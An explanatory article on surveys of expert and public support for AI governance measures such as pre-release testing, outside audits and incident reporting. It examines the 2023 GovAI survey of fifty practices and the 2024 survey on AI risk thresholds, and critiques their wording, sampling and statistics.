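# Surveys of expert and public support for AI governance measures

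## What a survey of support for AI governance measures can show

Surveys of support for AI governance measures ask people what AI companies and governments should do to reduce the harms of artificial intelligence. A governance measure is a specific action that the law could require of them or the public could expect, such as an outside audit of a model before its release. Since 2019, researchers and polling firms have surveyed AI company staff, academics, officials and the general public, and most have found large majorities in favour. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) found that 98% of the experts who answered its survey wanted leading AI companies to commission outside audits of their models. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government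 to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, while 9% preferred speed.

Figures this high are puzzling, because people who study the harms of AI disagree about which harms deserve attention. One loose community has a present-harm agenda and cares mainly about harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. Many of its members describe their work as AI ethics. Another community has a catastrophic-risk agenda and worries mainly about mass-casualty misuse of advanced AI, or about people losing control of it. Its members usually call their field AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes each side's complaints. Critics of AI safety say that a focus on speculative disasters draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI harms now. Critics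 of AI ethics say that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for engineers to act on. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two sides argue on social media and at conferences, and some opponents have made public wagers.

In the research literature, open disputes between the two fields are rare. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted 3,555 papers from the two fields by how they treat the other field, using a language model to score them and checking a subset by hand. They counted 32 papers that set out to discredit the other field, while 95.4% did not engage with it substantively. Roytburg and Miller found a similar gap in collaboration. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one field. Many researchers have therefore probably never had the chance to learn whether researchers in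 the other field mean the same thing by "audit".

### The measures

Three measures appear repeatedly in the surveys. Pre-deployment testing means assessing a model's risks before its release. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it commissioned a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, to look for risky behaviour such as persuasion and long-horizon planning. A third-party audit is an assessment of a model or a company by an outside body. An outside firm might check whether a developer carried out the risk assessment that a law requires, so that a regulator can act if it did not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defends such audits partly by citing research from several industries in which people believed an organisation's claims more readily after an audit. Incident reporting means telling a government, other companies or the public about accidents and near misses. One existing channel is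 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems.

The measures overlap. The work on GPT-4, for example, was both a test before release and an assessment by outsiders. Each name also covers several policies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a catalogue of AI rules, has separate codes for assessment by the developer, by an independent third party and by a national authority, and for tests of bias, capability and security. Those three testers and three subjects alone make nine different policies that could all be called "testing before release". The phrase also leaves open what happens when a model fails. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance arrangements, treats a statutory duty to assess a model before release as one indicator and a system of approval, licensing or filing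 as another. A person may well favour the duty and oppose the licence. The same index records whether rules on incident reporting extend to near misses, which many companies would find easier to leave unreported than accidents.

Respondents seldom see such distinctions. The survey by Schuett and colleagues asked about the statement that AGI labs "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and AGI labs are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that aim to build it. Respondents had to imagine who the auditor would be, what the auditor would examine and what would follow from a bad result. The statement on incidents was more exact, since it mentioned near misses and listed "appropriate state actors and other AGI labs" as the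 recipients of the reports.

### What a rating records

Many of these surveys use a Likert scale, which is an ordered set of answers, usually five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For each measure, respondents pick the answer closest to their opinion of it as they understand it. One answer doesn't limit the next, so a respondent can strongly agree with every measure in the list.

Researchers usually summarize the answers with one of two figures. Total agreement is the share of respondents who answer "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree", so it doesn't distinguish mild from firm support. A mean score is the average of the answers after each is given a number, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. The mean reflects some of the strength of opinion but doesn't show how much respondents differ. If all of 100 respondents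 somewhat agree, the mean is 1. If 75 strongly agree and 25 strongly disagree, the mean is also 1, because (75 × 2 − 25 × 2) / 100 = 1.

Neither figure shows which measures respondents would prioritize. In the invented example below, 100 people from each community rate the same twenty measures, including an audit before release.

| | Catastrophic-risk group | Present-harm group |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree with the audit | 80 | 20 |
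| Somewhat agree | 10 | 70 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat disagree | 5 | 5 |
| Total agreement with the audit | 90% | 90% |
| Mean score for the audit | 1.65 | 1.05 |
| Total agreement with each of the other nineteen measures | 55% to 88% | 91% to 99% |
| Rank of the audit by total agreement | 1st | 20th |

In both groups, 90% support audits, but the audit ranks first in one group and outside the top five in the other. That difference would matter to a legislature with time for only five measures. The audit's mean scores also differ, at 1.65 and 1.05, but a reader couldn't work out its rank from those scores alone. Even the ranks are an imperfect guide to priorities, because they are based on how much people agree with each measure. To learn what people would do first, a survey has to make them choose between measures or divide a fixed budget.

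Survey questions also usually omit a measure's drawbacks. Most people would like a company to test its product more thoroughly if testing had no drawbacks, and asking only whether companies should test is close to asking that. The Gallup question is a partial exception, since 80% supported rules even if they slowed development. But it combined AI safety with data security, so a respondent who cared only about leaks of personal data could agree without any view on dangerous models.

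Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask respondents why they agreed or disagreed. The reasons may matter little to a company deciding whether to hire an auditor, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether one audit would satisfy both agendas, because three quite different situations could produce the same 90% agreement.

### Why people with rival agendas might agree

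In the best case, people with different worries support the same measure because it reduces the harms that each group worries about. The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* finds considerable overlap between the regulation that safety researchers want and the regulation that fairness and accountability researchers want, and it argues that many proposals aimed at present harms would also promote safety. Audits are a plausible example because one outside team with early access to a model could check both whether it scores job applicants differently by race and whether it helps a novice make a pathogen.

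If shared benefit explains the agreement, a scholar of discrimination and a researcher who works on loss of control should both rate the audit highly when asked separately how well it reduces discrimination and how well it reduces the risk of catastrophe. If respondents gave it a high score for their own concern and a low score for the other, that would count against this explanation. Separate ratings are useful because a safeguard against one harm can make another worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite work in which methods for reducing toxic speech biased language models against marginalised groups. High scores for both harms would show only that respondents believe audits reduce both, and studies of audits would be needed to test whether they do.

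People can also agree on what to do while disagreeing on why. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that the parties to a legal controversy often agree on an outcome and a fairly narrow reason for it without agreeing on the underlying principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two people with different views of the danger might both vote for an outside audit, one because it will produce evidence that victims of discrimination can use in court, the other because it may reveal that a model can evade human control.

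Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed agreements of this kind for AI policy. They thought them suitable where the underlying dispute looks intractable and some practical problem is urgent, and they named four candidate areas:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- regulation of military AI
- protection of public debate against disinformation
- protection of citizens' political autonomy against opaque forms of control

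Testing, audits and incident reporting were not on the list, so applying the idea to them is an inference. The findings of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give it some support. In their comparison, papers in both fields raise concerns about weak governance, but AI ethics papers mainly discuss governance as a way to establish liability and accountability, while AI safety papers discuss it as a way to keep systems robust and reliable.

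Stix and Maas acknowledged that such agreements can fail. Because the parties skip the argument over reasons, they do not know where their agreement ends, and it may break down when a new question depends on those reasons. In a hypothetical case, a failed audit would bar a company from publishing its model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run the model. Someone who fears misuse would welcome the bar, but someone who fears that a handful of companies will control AI might reject it, and the audit with it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did find these two concerns in conflict in papers on open models. Stix and Maas also regarded such agreements as a stopgap, because a quick agreement on one policy can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to prefer a different one.

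Their other warning, which applies directly to surveys, is that a careless agreement may rest on a phrase so broad that it commits nobody to anything, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". They contrast this with a certification scheme that lists its safety tests. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, likewise distinguished agreement on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreement on particular practices. A survey statement about audits seems to describe a particular practice, but it may be closer to an abstract formulation because it leaves open who does the audit, what is audited and what the penalty is. If the high figures reflect an incompletely theorized agreement on the practice itself, support should hold when the wording becomes specific, but only as long as the details do not set one side's reasons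 against the other's.

The survey itself may also produce much of the agreement. Vague wording lets each respondent picture the version of a measure they like best, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract framing of their statements raised agreement. Some respondents also tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Experimenters can measure this habit, known as acquiescence, by changing the form of a question.

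The choice of respondents can have just as large an effect. A sampling frame is the list of people from whom researchers draw or invite their respondents. Schuett and colleagues used a list of 92 experts, of whom 51 replied. This was a purposive sample, because they chose people for their expertise instead of drawing them at random. That is a reasonable way to study a small field, but the result depends on who wrote the list. Schuett and colleagues say that their list was probably biased towards experts they already knew, and that it leaned strongly towards people with a record in AGI safety and governance. If they invited few people who focus on AI's present harms, even high agreement in the sample is weak evidence of what that group thinks.

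If wording or sampling explains the high figures, support should fall when statements become more specific or include a cost, or when researchers put the same questions to a different set of people. But specific wording could also reduce support by exposing a conflict of reasons within an incompletely theorized agreement. Support should fall in both communities if the original wording was merely vague, and much faster in one than in the other if their reasons conflict. The effect of including a cost is harder to interpret, because a person who sincerely believes that an audit reduces both kinds of harm may still think it too expensive. The explanations can also all be partly true of one survey, with some agreement reflecting a real common interest and some reflecting politeness or carelessness.

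All of these comparisons require knowing which agenda each respondent holds. Schuett and colleagues asked respondents for their gender and sector of work, but "academia" and "nonprofit organization" each include people from both communities, so researchers cannot break down the survey's 98% figure by agenda.

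## The 2023 survey of 51 experts on fifty practices for AI companies

In the spring of 2023, AI companies were putting powerful language models into products that millions of people used, without settled practices for doing so safely. Schuett and colleagues, a team of seven at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveyed experts to find out which safety practices already had broad support and which needed more work. In the team's simple model of how practices become law, companies try out different practices, some of these emerge as best practices, standards bodies write them into standards, and legislatures turn the standards into law. The team meant the survey to help best practices emerge, but hoped regulators would use the results too. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, so it is now a historical baseline and a poor guide to what the same experts think today.

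### Who answered

To choose its sample, the team picked the sectors it wanted to cover, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from outside those organisations. It judged expertise by a person's role and the number, quality and relevance of their publications, but it also considered whether people were available and willing to take part.

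The response rate of 55.4% is high for a survey of AI experts, although the 41 people who did not reply could have changed the results if they held different opinions. Respondents could tick more than one sector. Twenty-five of the 51, or 49%, said they worked at an AGI lab. The paper gives this group's share as 43.9% because it divides by the 57 answers to the sector question instead of the number of people. It counts Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Thirteen respondents ticked academia and 13 ticked civil society, which covered seven people at nonprofits and six at think tanks. Nobody ticked government, though several statements concerned what companies should tell governments.

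On 5 May, while the survey was still open, the team held a one-hour online workshop for the people on its invitation list. Twenty-one attended to discuss how companies could create and adopt safety practices, and the organisers reminded them to fill in the survey. Spending an hour with colleagues who took such practices seriously may have led those who responded afterwards to give some higher scores, but there is no way to tell by how much.

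### What they rated

The survey had fifty statements, 30 compulsory and 20 optional. The team drew them from AI companies' existing and planned practices, proposals in the research literature, and conversations with experts. The two statements quoted earlier, on audits and incident reporting, came from this survey.

The statement closest in name to pre-deployment testing was that companies should make a thorough effort to "identify, analyze, and evaluate risks from powerful models" before release. A company could do this without involving outsiders or changing its release plans, whatever it found. Two other statements were closer to testing in the ordinary sense. One was that companies should evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people. The other was that they should use external red teams, groups of outsiders who deliberately attack or misuse a system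 to find its weaknesses.

Respondents took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey, or at most 22 seconds per statement for someone who rated only the compulsory ones and about 13 seconds for someone who rated all fifty. That is enough time to react to an idea, but hardly enough to think through who would audit a model and what should happen if it failed. The statements also gave no dates for adopting the practices, and Schuett and colleagues accept that some respondents may have read "should" as meaning now and others as meaning when AGI is close.

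### Almost everyone agreed with almost everything

Total agreement averaged 85.2% across the fifty statements, and the average score was 1.39 on the scale from −2 to 2. Of the 2,285 answers, 103 (4.5%) expressed disagreement. More than half of respondents agreed with all but one of the statements, which was that companies should notify one another before they release powerful models.

The table gives results for six of the more popular statements and for the five with the lowest scores. The percentages include people who answered "I don't know", while the mean scores exclude them.

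| AI companies should... | Strongly agree | Total agreement | Total disagreement | Mean score | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 92.2% | 98.0% | 0% | 1.90 | 51 |
| Evaluate dangerous capabilities | 86.3% | 98.0% | 0% | 1.88 | 51 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 84.3% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.80 | 51 |
| Commission external red teams | 82.4% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.76 | 51 |
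| Report accidents and near misses | 76.5% | 96.1% | 2.0% | 1.72 | 51 |
| Pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 74.5% | 92.2% | 3.9% | 1.61 | 51 |
| Notify a state before release | 25.5% | 72.5% | 9.8% | 0.90 | 51 |
| Notify people whom a model will harm | 22.2% | 55.6% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 36 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine models before release | 17.9% | 59.0% | 15.4% | 0.72 | 39 |
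| Avoid releasing models far more capable than any existing one | 21.6% | 56.8% | 16.2% | 0.64 | 37 |
| Notify other companies before release | 10.5% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 0.44 | 38 |

Seven statements tied at 98% total agreement, meaning that all but one of the 51 respondents agreed. They are the four in the table, plus restrictions on how people may use a model, monitoring of released systems, and internal review of research before publication. The share who strongly agreed ranges from 92% for risk assessment to 75% for internal review. Even this share is an imperfect way to rank the practices, because respondents who gave the highest rating to both risk assessment and audits could not show which they thought mattered more.

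### Where support dropped

Few respondents opposed even the least popular statements. For example, 16 people agreed that companies should notify other companies before a release, 5 disagreed, and 17 either took no side or did not know. Those 17 may have found the idea unfamiliar or, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, doubted that it could work.

Support for notifying states depended on the occasion. Forty-nine of the 51 respondents wanted companies to report accidents and near misses to states and other companies, but only 37 wanted companies to notify a state before a release. All 51 rated both statements, so at least 12 supported reports after an accident without supporting notice before a release. A single question about whether companies should keep governments informed about risks would not have shown this difference.

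Notice before a release is the more demanding of the two for a company. A government that receives notice can object, and competitors that receive it learn that a rival product is coming. Workshop participants named the pressure to race and the risk of breaking antitrust law among the obstacles to common practices. Yet the respondents had no general objection to helping competitors. Of the 38 people who rated the statement that companies should share information about security threats and incidents with one another, 35 agreed and none disagreed. Such information helps every company defend itself and reveals little about the sharing company's products.

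The popular statements also leave companies more freedom to decide whether and when to release a model. A developer can assess the risks, hire an auditor, commission a red team and still release the model on the planned date. The statement against jumps in capability would forbid some releases, however safe the model. Pausing development is also a severe step, and 92% supported it, but only if a company finds "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Each respondent could decide what counted as sufficient, and a person who doubted that any model would soon reach that point could agree without expecting companies to have to pause.

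This pattern is weak evidence that much of the agreement comes from wording that is vague and mentions no drawbacks. The statements differ in substance as well as wording, and an expert may have good reasons to prefer audits to notices. A fairer test would describe the same measure in general terms to some respondents and in detail to others. Making some statements optional is a less likely cause of the low scores. Four of the five lowest-scoring statements were optional, but so was the statement that companies should have a plan for security incidents such as cyberattacks, and 97% of those who rated it agreed.

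### Differences between company staff and others

Schuett and colleagues report that staff at AI companies agreed with the statements more than others did, with an average score of 1.54, against 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for people in civil society. In *New Survey*, a summary for GovAI's website, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues inferred that the experts closest to the technology are the most supportive. This may be reassuring, since these people would have to carry out the practices.

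The scores for single statements suggest a less simple picture.

| AI companies should... | Company staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Register large training runs with a state | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Notify a state before release | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
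| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine models before release | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

All three groups supported outside audits almost equally. Company staff were less supportive than the others of pausing and of telling governments about their plans, and more supportive of opening their models to outside researchers and to rivals, but none of these differences was statistically significant. They might reflect a preference for scrutiny by other researchers over scrutiny by the state, but I would be wary of that interpretation because it relies on the largest gaps in a long table.

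The gaps on pausing and on notifying a state are each more than twice their standard error, a measure of how much a difference might vary by chance. Either gap would probably pass the usual 5% threshold if it were the only comparison. But with fifty statements, two or three gaps should pass that threshold by chance even if company staff and everyone else held identical views. The team corrected for this. The correction makes real differences harder to detect in groups this small, so the lack of a significant result does not show that the groups agree.

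### A problem with the group test

The overall averages of company staff and academics did differ significantly (p < 0.001), but there is reason to doubt that result. Schuett and colleagues used a Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other. U is the number of pairs in which the member of a chosen group has the higher score, with ties counting as half. They report a U of 325,295, but 25 company staff and 13 academics make only 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, so U cannot exceed 325.

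Judging by the size of the reported U, 325,295, the team probably compared individual ratings rather than people. Twenty-five people rating fifty statements give up to 1,250 ratings and 13 people give up to 650, so there could be up to 1,250 × 650 = 812,500 pairs, enough for a U of that size. The U of 1,106,715 reported for the comparison of company staff with civil society is too large even for individual ratings, so it must come from an error or from some other way of counting.

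Treating ratings as the units overstates significance because the test assumes independent observations, and someone who rates one statement generously tends to rate others generously too. If each person gives *m* ratings and the correlation between two ratings from the same person is *ρ*, a standard formula says that *N* ratings carry roughly as much information about the group's average as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.2, for illustration, the 1,250 ratings from company staff are worth about 1,250 / 10.8 ≈ 116 independent ratings. Counting all 1,250 as independent makes ordinary differences between people look like strong evidence of a difference between sectors. Averaging each person's ratings first avoids this, and the test then compares 25 averages from company staff with 13 from the other group.

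The averages are also in doubt. The paper lists each sector's mean score for every statement, and the simple average of those fifty means is 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead. The list covers 11 academics while the text gives 13, but the two missing people could hardly account for a drop from 1.45 to 1.16. They would have had to disagree with the statements on average, and the whole survey recorded only 103 disagreements. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the team withheld the sector data to protect respondents' anonymity. Until someone with access repeats it, there is little evidence that company staff are the most supportive.

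### Criticism of the survey

In 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the paper. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both evaluators thought highly of the paper, and discloses a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (The Unjournal, 2025) praises the survey as relevant to policy but warns that safety-minded people may be over-represented in it, and that agreement with a practice in the abstract is hard to interpret as support for implementing it in the real world. The evaluators also asked whether respondents would still want red teams and audits if these significantly delayed a product, and noted that companies might naturally agree with statements drawn from their own practices.

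The results partly support the point about companies' own practices. According to the team, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already used red teams and were working on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had announced plans for outside audits. Each of these practices had 98% agreement. The team found no public sign that the companies had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team, and those statements scored between 1.29 and 1.39. But the team also found no public information on how far companies reported safety incidents, and 49 of the 51 respondents still agreed with incident reporting. Familiarity may have raised support for some statements without explaining the popularity of all of them.

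Schuett and colleagues anticipated the complaint about abstraction in their paper, two years before the evaluations. They call the high level of agreement "a feature, not a bug", because practices with broad support can then be "made concrete, developed, and enshrined". This is a fair defence of using the survey to draw up a list of practices. If nearly every expert had rejected outside audits in principle, nobody would need to work out the details. The defence is less convincing for another use the team proposes, helping American regulators and legislators prioritize policies. A regulator who sees 98% agreement on seven proposals, with no information on their costs, learns very little about which to take up first.

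The team suspects that abstract wording raised the scores overall but lowered them for some statements on how to release a model, such as the one that companies should release models in stages, beginning with a few users. Experts may have hesitated to agree strongly with a general rule because they think the right approach depends on the model. More detail could therefore raise support for some practices and lower it for others, but the 2023 survey cannot show which.

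### Whose concerns were missing

Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named, and 18 stayed anonymous. Eleven of the 33 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation. Others worked at organisations whose names indicate an interest in extreme risks, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Two came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, and one from GovAI itself. None of the 33 listed a civil rights group, trade union, consumer organisation or government body as their affiliation. All the universities listed are in Britain, the United States or Canada.

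Affiliation is only a rough guide to what a person worries about, and some of the 33 named respondents may well care more about discrimination than about loss of control. The 18 anonymous respondents could have included others focused on present harms, but probably not many. In all, 25 respondents said they worked at the companies, but only about a dozen of the named respondents did. Roughly a dozen of the anonymous respondents were therefore probably company staff too, which leaves perhaps six who were not.

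The team looked for experts in AGI safety and governance, so the 25 company staff were not a cross-section of their industry and probably included many whose job was to make AI safer. Their support for audits is weak evidence of what engineers who build products or executives who set release dates would think.

The team looked for groups of respondents with similar patterns of answers using k-means clustering, which sorts people so that those within a group are as alike as possible. The best fit had four groups, but they were poorly separated. This is weak evidence that the sample contained no rival camps, because the analysis mixed people's ratings with their gender and sector, and with so few respondents it could easily have missed a small group with different priorities.

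The statements had a similar slant to the sample. None of the fifty mentions discrimination, privacy or fraud. The statement on dangerous capabilities lists misuse, manipulation and the pursuit of power as examples, so a company could fully comply with it without checking whether its model treats people differently by race. Three statements come closest to the present-harm agenda. Monitoring released systems, including their effects on society, reached 98%, but the other two had much less support. Notifying the people whom a model will harm scored 0.89, and 22% of those who rated it did not know what to think. A general risk management system focused on the company's impact on society scored 1.00, and 26% did not know. For that system, at least, the team attributes the result to its own wording, which cited technical frameworks that many respondents had probably never heard of.

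When asked what was missing, respondents proposed another fifty practices, several of which reflect common concerns in AI ethics. Some wrote that companies should disclose the labour practices behind their training data and the environmental costs of their systems. Others wanted companies to set up ways for affected communities to give feedback, or to let the public help decide how much risk is acceptable. Almost all the suggestions came from one respondent each, and the others had no chance to rate them, so the survey doesn't show how widely the experts support these ideas.

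Schuett and colleagues advised future researchers to invite a wider range of people, including junior researchers, specialists in safety engineering and in the social study of science and technology, and experts from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did not mention scholars of discrimination or civil rights lawyers.

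## The 2024 survey on thresholds: what more specific questions reveal

If a law requires safeguards for dangerous AI models, someone has to decide which models are dangerous enough to need them. A threshold settles this in advance. It is a level of computing power, capability or risk at which a company must do more, such as test a model further, add safeguards or stop work on it.

Suppose a company trains a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or basic calculations. The European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risks, so this model would face closer scrutiny. If tests then showed that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, it might have crossed a capability threshold, in which case the company would have to add safeguards before release. A red line is stricter. It marks a capability that is unacceptable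 whatever the safeguards, so a company whose model crossed it would have to halt.

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of the harm itself. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, gives an example from aviation in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. US regulators accept at most a one-in-a-billion chance, per flight hour, of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Such probabilities are much harder to estimate for a new AI model because there is little data on past accidents.

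Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about all four types in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Jonas Schuett also led the 2023 survey of fifty practices, but the new survey was a joint project of GovAI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, respondents rated 98 statements on the same five-point scale as in 2023. This time they saw definitions of the main terms first, and many statements named a particular metric, decision-maker or consequence.

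### Who took part

The team invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Of those invited, 166 took part, a response rate of 43.8%. Among those who gave their sector, 25.9% worked in academia, 24.1% in the public sector, 21.6% in the private sector and 20.7% in civil society. Just under a third lived in the United States.

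This group was more varied than the 2023 sample, in which nobody reported working for a government. The respondents who agreed to be named include officials from several countries and people from the World Privacy Forum, the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD, Google, Microsoft and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI. But the sample was still purposive, and the team did not ask respondents which harms worried them most.

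Every question was optional, and many people stopped early. Between 158 and 161 people rated each statement in the first question, but only 112 to 114 rated those in the last.

### Agreement on aims, division over means

Schuett, Choi and colleagues mainly report mean scores, but the minimum level of total agreement can be worked out from a mean. The highest rating is 2, and people who don't agree either add nothing to the mean or lower it. So if the mean is *M*, at least *M*/2 of those who gave a rating must have agreed.

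The most popular statement was that "thresholds should be verifiable by external actors". Its mean score was 1.56, so at least 78% agreed. At least 73% agreed that "thresholds should be future-proof", which the survey explained as updating them periodically, and at least 73% agreed that governments should be able to enforce what companies must do after a breach. The true shares were probably well above these minimums. In the 2023 survey, for example, the statement on notifying a state before release had a mean of 0.90, which implies that at least 45% agreed, and the actual share was 72.5%.

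At least 71% of respondents also rejected thresholds "set solely by AI companies", and at least 51% rejected having companies set them for now and governments eventually. At least 54% wanted thresholds set by panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. At least 56% wanted different thresholds to serve different purposes and use different metrics.

Support was weaker for many statements that chose between the options.

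| Subject | General statement | Mean | More specific statement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 | State actors should do the verifying | 0.89 |
| Consequences | Governments should be able to enforce what companies must do after a breach | 1.46 | Companies should pause at a capability threshold if they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
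| Justification | Thresholds should rest on explicit arguments | 1.42 | Risk thresholds should rest on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Metric | Different thresholds should use different metrics | 1.13 | Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Who decides | Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 | Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |

None of the 98 statements proposed a number for how much risk to accept, which is the hardest question. Respondents could therefore agree that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (mean 1.25) while imagining very different levels. There was also little enthusiasm for numerical thresholds in principle, with 32.2% neither agreeing nor disagreeing that thresholds should be numerical.

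### How much specificity explains

Some support is inevitably lost when a statement moves from an aim to one means of achieving it. People who want risk thresholds to rest on expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis or the standards of other dangerous industries can all agree that thresholds need a justification, but they may not support each other's methods. Those three methods scored almost the same, at 0.63, 0.59 and 0.61. Their lower scores show that strong support for the aim is a poor guide to which method people would accept, but they don't show that support for the aim was insincere.

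More detail could also raise support. The statement that "unaccredited or accredited third-party auditors" should check for breaches had a mean of 0.46, compared with 1.28 when the statement specified accredited third parties. Many of the experts who supported outside audits in 2023 may have had accredited auditors in mind.

Support also depended on what triggered the action. Notifying an independent public body, such as the EU AI Office, scored 1.35 when a company crosses a red line, 1.16 when it exceeds a capability threshold and 0.79 when it exceeds a compute threshold. The three statements are equally specific, so specificity cannot explain the difference. Respondents apparently wanted firmer action where there was stronger evidence of danger, and heavy compute use is only indirect evidence.

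Pausing development after crossing a red line had a mean score of 1.27, partly because the survey defined red lines as unacceptable capabilities, which made it easy to agree that a company should stop. Support may be lower for a red line on a specific subject. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could take over AI research. The researchers were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, although almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. These findings are only loosely comparable with the thresholds survey because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to an interview, and they discussed the issue instead of rating statements.

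Private-sector respondents were less supportive of some specific measures than other respondents were. Using compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny had a mean of −0.17 in the private sector and 0.79 elsewhere. For notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, the means were 0.50 and 1.33. Both gaps are among the five largest the team found, so chance has probably exaggerated them. The groups were also small. All five private-sector means in the paper are multiples of 1/12, which fits a group of 12 or 24 people. The private sector here is also broader than the AI industry, since the named respondents include people from PwC, an accounting and consulting firm.

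### Difficulty or disagreement

The specific statements may have been harder or less familiar, which would lead more respondents to answer "I don't know". One group of statements did show this pattern. The five statements with the highest rates of "I don't know" all concerned how many thresholds or tiers there should be. The rate was 13.7% for "at least two tiers of training compute thresholds", 12.4% for a single compute threshold, and between 8.7% and 9.9% for three statements on risk thresholds. Another 24.2% neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement about two tiers of compute thresholds, so about 38% took no position on it.

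The real "don't know" rates may be higher than those reported. Each of the five percentages matches a whole number of people out of 161, which suggests that 161 was the denominator, but only 114 to 120 people rated the statements on this topic. For example, 22 people are 13.7% of 161 but 19% of 116. Either way, many experts had no settled view on how many tiers there should be, and the means close to zero for several of these statements are weak evidence that experts disagreed.

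Difficulty explains less of the division elsewhere. Schuett, Choi and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation, which shows how widely ratings spread around their mean. These five statements had the widest spread:

- some thresholds should use training compute
- capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development
- open models, whose weights are broadly available, should have separate thresholds
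- AI companies should have the main responsibility for finding and applying adequate safeguards
- accredited or unaccredited outside auditors should check for breaches

None of them is among the five statements with the most "don't know" answers. Compute thresholds also divide specialists who have written about them at length, and lack of familiarity cannot explain that dispute. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers favour such thresholds if governments design them well, others reject them as a poor guide to risk, and a third group would use them only alongside measures closer to the risk itself.

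The "don't know" rate is an imperfect test, however, because an unsure respondent can also pick the middle of the scale or skip the statement. On using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause, 21.7% neither agreed nor disagreed, perhaps because they were uncertain or thought it depends on the case. The people who found the questions hardest may also have left first, which would make the rates for later statements understate the difficulty. The general statements about the qualities of a good threshold came first, when the most people were still answering, so some of the difference between general and specific statements could come from the change in who was answering.

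The questionnaire also never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this may have implied they were. When the team presented early results at a meeting in November 2024, the experts there raised the question. According to a summary by the OECD (2025), they thought a threshold might suit a risk that rises sharply beyond some value, as with speed limits for cars, but might not suit other cases.

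### What the public consultation added

A parallel OECD consultation, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, gave people more room to object by letting them answer in their own words. The OECD asked six open questions, including how appropriate compute thresholds were and what requirements should apply to a system that exceeds a threshold. The consultation ran from 26 July to 1 October 2024 and drew 45 participants.

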